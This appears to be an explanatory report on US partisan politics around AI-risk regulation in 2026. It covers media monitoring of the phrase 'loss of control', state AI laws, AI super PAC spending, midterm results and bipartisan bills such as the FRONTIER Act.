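Suppose a charity tracks the phrase "loss of control" in politicians' statements in news stories about AI. In this invented example, Democrats use the phrase 22 times in June and Republicans use it 18 times. In September, Democrats use it 90 times and Republicans 30. The Democratic share has risen from 55% to 75%, which looks like the start of a partisan split.

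An analyst first removes copies and finds that 40 of the Democratic statements come from a single agency story that many newspapers printed. That leaves 50 Democratic statements and 30 Republican ones, a Democratic share of about 63%. With so few statements, a rise from 55% to 63% could easily be due to chance. Republicans are also using the phrase more than they did in June.

The analyst then reads the Republican statements and finds that 4 of the 18 from June dismissed the danger, compared with 20 of the 30 from September. This change is too large to attribute to chance, and it is more worrying than the first figure because it concerns what Republicans believe, or at least what they are willing to say. The software's count of who used the phrase would not have shown it.

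The charity could offer private briefings to Republicans, starting with the ten who took the danger seriously in their September statements. In its own material, it could explain the phrase each time it appears, for example by saying that engineers might be unable to shut a system down. It probably shouldn't drop the phrase, because researchers use it, it appears in draft laws, and opponents could attach a party label to a replacement just as quickly. Publicly complaining that Democrats had politicised the phrase would be worse, because it would lead Republican readers to associate the phrase with Democrats.

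Staff should choose the threshold for action before they see the figures. They might agree to act only if most Republican statements dismiss the danger for four weeks in a row, and to check whether one senator made many of them. If one senator made 15 of the 20 dismissive statements, talking to his office would make more sense than writing a new communications strategy.

### Objections to acting on the numbers

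There is little evidence that monitoring helps prevent a partisan split. The COVID-19 studies and the work by Allaham and colleagues measured differences between the parties or between news outlets, but none tested whether a warning helped anyone prevent a split. A proper test would be hard to run. Researchers could give monthly monitoring reports to 20 of 40 state campaign groups and compare the party gaps a year later, but one speech by the president could affect all 40 states at once.

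A campaign group can at least record every alarm, how it responded and what happened next. This would show how many alarms were false and how much staff time they took, though it couldn't prove that the responses worked. Until better evidence exists, it makes sense to spend little on monitoring. Most of the cost is staff time spent checking the software's output, and a small group might get more from regular calls to a dozen journalists and legislative staff.

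Monitoring can also encourage campaigners to tell people what they want to hear. Tech Oversight points out that campaigns poll voters and test messages before they pay for adverts, and treats the number of adverts as a sign that the message works. A safety group that followed this reasoning would talk about electricity bills, since existential risk did worst among the messages that Trippenbach and colleagues compared. The group might become more popular while saying less about the danger it was set up to reduce. One safeguard is to let monitoring influence the words, examples and messengers a group uses, but never its estimate of the risk or the policy it asks for.

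The same figures are just as useful to people who want a partisan fight. Tech Oversight published its count days before the election and urged Democrats to "step on the gas". Party strategists can use a large party difference in advertising, which a nonpartisan group would treat as a warning, to find an issue on which the other side is vulnerable. Keeping the data private wouldn't solve this, because parties can buy advertising data themselves and smaller groups often can't. Publishing the method along with the figures at least lets critics find problems such as Tech Oversight's choice of advertisers. A charity that published counts by candidate near an election would also have to make sure they didn't amount to a rating of the candidates.

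Monitoring social media raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring adverts or news. Politicians know the public will examine their statements, but a nurse who posts about AI at her hospital probably doesn't expect a campaign group to store her name with a label for her political views, even if the post was public. European data protection law treats political opinions as especially sensitive for this reason. A group could reduce the harm by storing only weekly totals and deleting the posts, but its analysts then couldn't recheck old labels when they changed models.

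Chatbot monitoring involves a similar compromise. AI Watchman sends its own questions, so it doesn't need users' private conversations, but it can't show how a chatbot answers someone who has used it for a year. Researchers could ask volunteers to donate their conversations, although people who agree may not be typical users.

A campaign group that wants to track party cues rarely needs posts by private citizens. It can collect only posts by members of Congress, governors and candidates, which gave the earliest signal of the partisan split over COVID-19.

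## Does partisan conflict help or hinder laws on AI risk?

For people who want laws on AI risk, a partisan split matters mostly because a party can rarely pass a federal law without help from the other party. A party that wins an election can still investigate AI companies, pass laws in the states it governs and stop Congress from overriding those laws. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, so the evidence comes from votes on narrower questions, state laws and one set of elections.

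### What one party can do alone

Democrats' new majorities fall short of the 60 Senate votes that most bills need and the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democratic seats in the new House. That is slightly more than earlier tallies, so a House override would need fewer Republican votes than those tallies implied.

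| Step | What it requires | Can Democrats do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI executives testify | Control of a committee | Yes |
| Stop Congress from overriding state AI laws | A majority in either chamber | Yes |
| Pass a state AI law | A majority in the legislature and the governor's signature | Yes, in states they govern |
| Pass a federal AI law that Trump signs | A House majority and 60 senators | No, they need at least 4 Republican senators and Trump |
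| Pass a federal AI law that Trump vetoes | Two-thirds of each chamber | No, they need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives |

Budget bills are the main exception, because they need only a simple majority in the Senate. But Senate rules exclude provisions that have little to do with spending or taxes, so a safety-testing requirement would probably not qualify.

The 60-vote rule usually favours people who want no law. After the election, a spokesman for Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC network, told Bloomberg that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", in a story carried by NDTV Profit. But the network also needs 60 votes, because it hopes to replace the state laws with a single federal one. If the parties deadlock, neither side gets its federal law and the state laws stay in force. Deadlock is therefore less harmful to people who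 want regulation than it first appears, as long as the state laws are strong enough.

### The vote to leave the states alone

In 2025 Republicans nearly blocked those state laws without any Democratic votes. The House put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, on a motion from the Republican Marsha Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell. The rest of the bill then passed 51 to 50, with no Democrats in favour.

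Democrats couldn't have removed the ban alone. The state laws survived because some Republican senators and governors also objected to it, which is strong evidence for keeping supporters in both parties.

The senators agreed less than the 99 votes suggest, though. Ted Cruz, who had led the Senate effort to pass the ban, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. Senators could also vote to let states make rules because of child safety or states' rights, without having any view on loss of control.

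The Trump administration then tried the same thing without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules override some of those laws. None of these moves is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, so their legal force is uncertain.

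### States that one party governs

In California, Democrats hold the governorship and more than two-thirds of both legislative chambers, so they don't need Republican votes, but they still disagreed with each other about AI safety legislation. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill by the state senator Scott Wiener out of concern that it would stifle innovation. In September 2025, Newsom signed a milder bill that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

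New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, had support from both parties. In June 2025 it passed the state Senate by 58 votes to 1 and the Assembly by 119 to 22. Democrats held 41 Senate seats and 103 Assembly seats, so at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican Assembly members voted for it. The bill would have passed without them, so they may have voted for it without feeling strongly about it. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

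Colorado's experience complicates the argument that laws last longer when both parties support them. Its 2024 AI Act mainly covered discrimination by software that helps make decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department sued over it. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement in May 2026 that relies on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The law was weakened even though Democrats governed Colorado throughout.

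Republican states have acted too. Texas passed a law in 2025 that mostly bans deliberate misuse, such as building AI to encourage self-harm. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. He withdrew it, but he criticised AI companies' political money during his campaign for the state Senate, and defying Trump on AI did not stop him from winning his primary in June.

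Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia plans to bring the bill back. It would require companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, and would protect employees who disclose problems. Democrats have imposed much the same duties in California. If Utah passes the bill, that would be the best sign yet that both parties can support this kind of law.

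### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord under which the companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is not enforceable in court, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

Just over two weeks earlier, Trump had said that the AI dangers people warned about "won't happen". His change of tone during an election campaign is roughly what Lovely would predict from pressure on a popular issue. But the heads of leading AI companies had also asked for slower development that month, so Democratic criticism was only one of the pressures on him. He also agreed to something far weaker than the freeze Lovely hopes for, and any of the companies could stop complying without breaking a law.

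### How much the AI networks spent

The 2026 elections were the first in which rival groups spent heavily over AI policy. Estimates of their spending differ widely, mostly because they count different things. The figures below come from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) and two sources introduced earlier.

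| Source | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Sledge | $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only |
| Gage | $72.3 million | All AI-focused super PACs' spending in federal races, as reported by 6 November |
| Stan | $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races, from a different tracker |
| NDTV Profit | Over $63 million and at least $54 million | Public First, by its own count, and Leading the Future |
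| White | $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency groups together |

Most of the $250 million came from cryptocurrency groups, so anyone who quotes it as AI money is badly overstating the total.

Both networks concentrated on primaries. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on them because it thought money was more effective there at making candidates known and shaping their views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

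### The primary that Alex Bores lost

The most expensive fight was between Democrats. In June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for a House seat in Manhattan. One early advert warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" (WYSU, 2026). Public First spent about $15 million to help him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives $19 million because it includes other groups that support AI safety.

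Bores, a prominent advocate of AI regulation, lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue the same AI rules, so Leading the Future didn't get an opponent of regulation elected. Its attacks on Bores may even have helped him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before they began. AI money probably didn't decide the race, because Lasher was the favourite and former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support him.

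The primary suggests that once most of a party's candidates support a policy, defeating one of them makes little difference. That is encouraging for people who want a party to adopt AI safety. It isn't evidence of how Republicans would react, since they couldn't vote in it.

The attack also cost Leading the Future a planned $25 million donation, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped after the company's employees objected.

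### Who won in November

According to Bloomberg's count, carried by NDTV Profit, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won seats in Congress, with two races still undecided, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Leading the Future's success rate is higher mostly because it chose safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows the same effect for a cryptocurrency network that claimed a success rate of about 92%. The network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

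The candidates' party explains the results better than who funded them. Gage names 13 candidates in discussing how the two networks' main bets turned out:

| Network | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |

Thirteen candidates is a small sample, and some of these races were never close. Wiener, for example, won a House seat in San Francisco that no Republican could have taken. Still, all five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever side of the AI debate had paid for their adverts. In one Florida district, the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, supported by Leading the Future, beat the Republican Scott Singer, supported by Public First.

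These results don't show that voters punished Republicans for supporting AI safeguards. Public First had spent much of its money months earlier, including $960,000 on Rhett Marques's Republican primary in Alabama. Testing whether its support helped or hurt would require comparing the Republicans it backed with those who ran in similar districts without its support. The Republicans it backed may have lost by less than the others.

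The defeats matter for future laws whatever caused them. Public First wanted committed supporters in both parties, but its new allies in Congress are mostly Democrats. In Michigan, Mike Rogers, one of the Republicans who had called for slower development, lost to Abdul El-Sayed, who wants to ban superintelligence. The Senate will have a stronger advocate for restricting AI, but Democrats will have one fewer Republican to ask for a vote. Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group, had spent about $1 million to help Rogers despite his position.

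Two other groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, attacked candidates over their links to the AI industry. Gage reports that all 11 of their targets lost, but the Ohio senator Jon Husted is on both lists, so there were really ten. Nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that wave. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, whose defeat the wave can't explain. His is the only defeat that clearly fits the claim that AI money has become a liability, and he could have lost for many other reasons.

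Backing a winning candidate doesn't guarantee their loyalty either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida. He then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

### What were people voting about?

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation, cites polls that seem to contradict this. In an October New York Times/Siena poll, less than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their choice. In a Gallup poll, voters ranked the subject tenth of 11 issues.

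Both results can be true, because a voter may call several issues major factors but can name only one as the most important. AI seems to have concerned many voters but decided the votes of very few. The exit poll also asked about AI and data centres together, so someone angry about an electricity bill would have given the same answer as someone afraid of losing control of AI.

In the states for which the Cato Institute gives figures, voters who called AI a major factor were more likely to choose Democrats. But Democrats were already more worried about AI, so the figures don't show that AI changed their votes. Voters also had other reasons to reject Republicans. The Straits Times' *US midterms* mentions the cost of living and the war in Iran, and notes that the president's party usually loses seats in midterms.

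The two networks' adverts also told voters little about AI, as Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, reports.

Local votes on data centres gave the clearest result, although the counts differ slightly. By 6 November, Gage had counted 40 of 41 measures going against the industry, with the one exception in Harwood, North Dakota. The Center for AI Safety later counted 44 of 45. Bloomberg counted cities rather than ballot questions, and found 43 that voted for restrictions. According to the Cato Institute, 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and they ranged from outright bans to rules on zoning and approval.

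Opposition to data centres clearly reached voters in both parties. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, the Democrat Annie Andrews beat the Republican senator Darline Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline". Committees linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million on Graham. Andrews also campaigned on children's safety online and phone-free schools, but none of these issues, including data centres, is about losing control of AI. The election is good evidence that ties to the AI industry didn't protect Republicans, but much weaker evidence that voters want laws to prevent a catastrophe.

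Some Republican professionals have drawn the lesson Lovely would want. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Politico that the message about beating China "did not resonate at all" where the party needed it (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Lovely's argument depends on Trump and the party's leaders in Congress reaching the same conclusion. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* suggests that a poor result could prompt them to reconsider, but by early December Trump had not agreed to any binding safety law.

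### Congress after the election

Democrats moved first on investigations, which need no Republican votes. Their House committee leaders asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of finding them. As the minority, they could only ask, but from January they will be able to issue subpoenas.

The party also began to argue about who would be in charge. Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their powers. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI.

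Meanwhile, the parties continued to work together on several bills. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect households from the cost of powering data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so at least 26 Republicans voted to advance it. The bill still faces amendments and a final vote.

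House leaders of both parties also supported using the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, to limit sales of advanced AI chips to China. A scandal over Nvidia's links to a company suspected of supplying China had made the issue urgent. Republicans often use fear of China as an argument against regulating AI, but here it was a reason to restrict an AI company.

More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, chaired by two Democrats and a Republican. It plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system fails. The caucus shows that a bitter election didn't end cooperation between the parties, but it may not be evidence that the election encouraged cooperation, because *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that members of Congress had already become more willing to regulate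 AI by September.

The strictest proposals, such as Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence, come from the left. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have a narrower joint bill, which would let people sue the companies behind AI agents that hack into their systems. Bipartisan progress on such bills offers little reassurance to advocates who think only a ban would be enough.

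The FRONTIER Act is the most useful case, because it covers AI risk directly and the election has already changed it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft in June. The draft would require independent audits and incident reports, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on an AI model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". In return, it would bar states from adding their own rules on some of the same subjects for three years. One safety group said at the time that the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

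On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a stronger version that would let states keep any law stricter than the federal one and require companies to disclose more when they use AI to build better AI. Lau and colleagues note that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

This is some evidence for both views of partisanship. The Democratic victory strengthened the bill within weeks, which quiet negotiation had not done since June. It also put Republican support at risk, and the bill will need at least four Republican senators and Trump's signature. The changes needn't divide the parties, since some Republicans want them too. Fiefia, for example, has criticised the three-year limit on state laws, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

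If Obernolte accepts the new text, the election will have led to a stronger bill that both parties can support. If he refuses and Republican senators agree with him, House Democrats could pass their version in 2027 only for it to fail in the Senate, and the states would remain the main regulators of AI companies.
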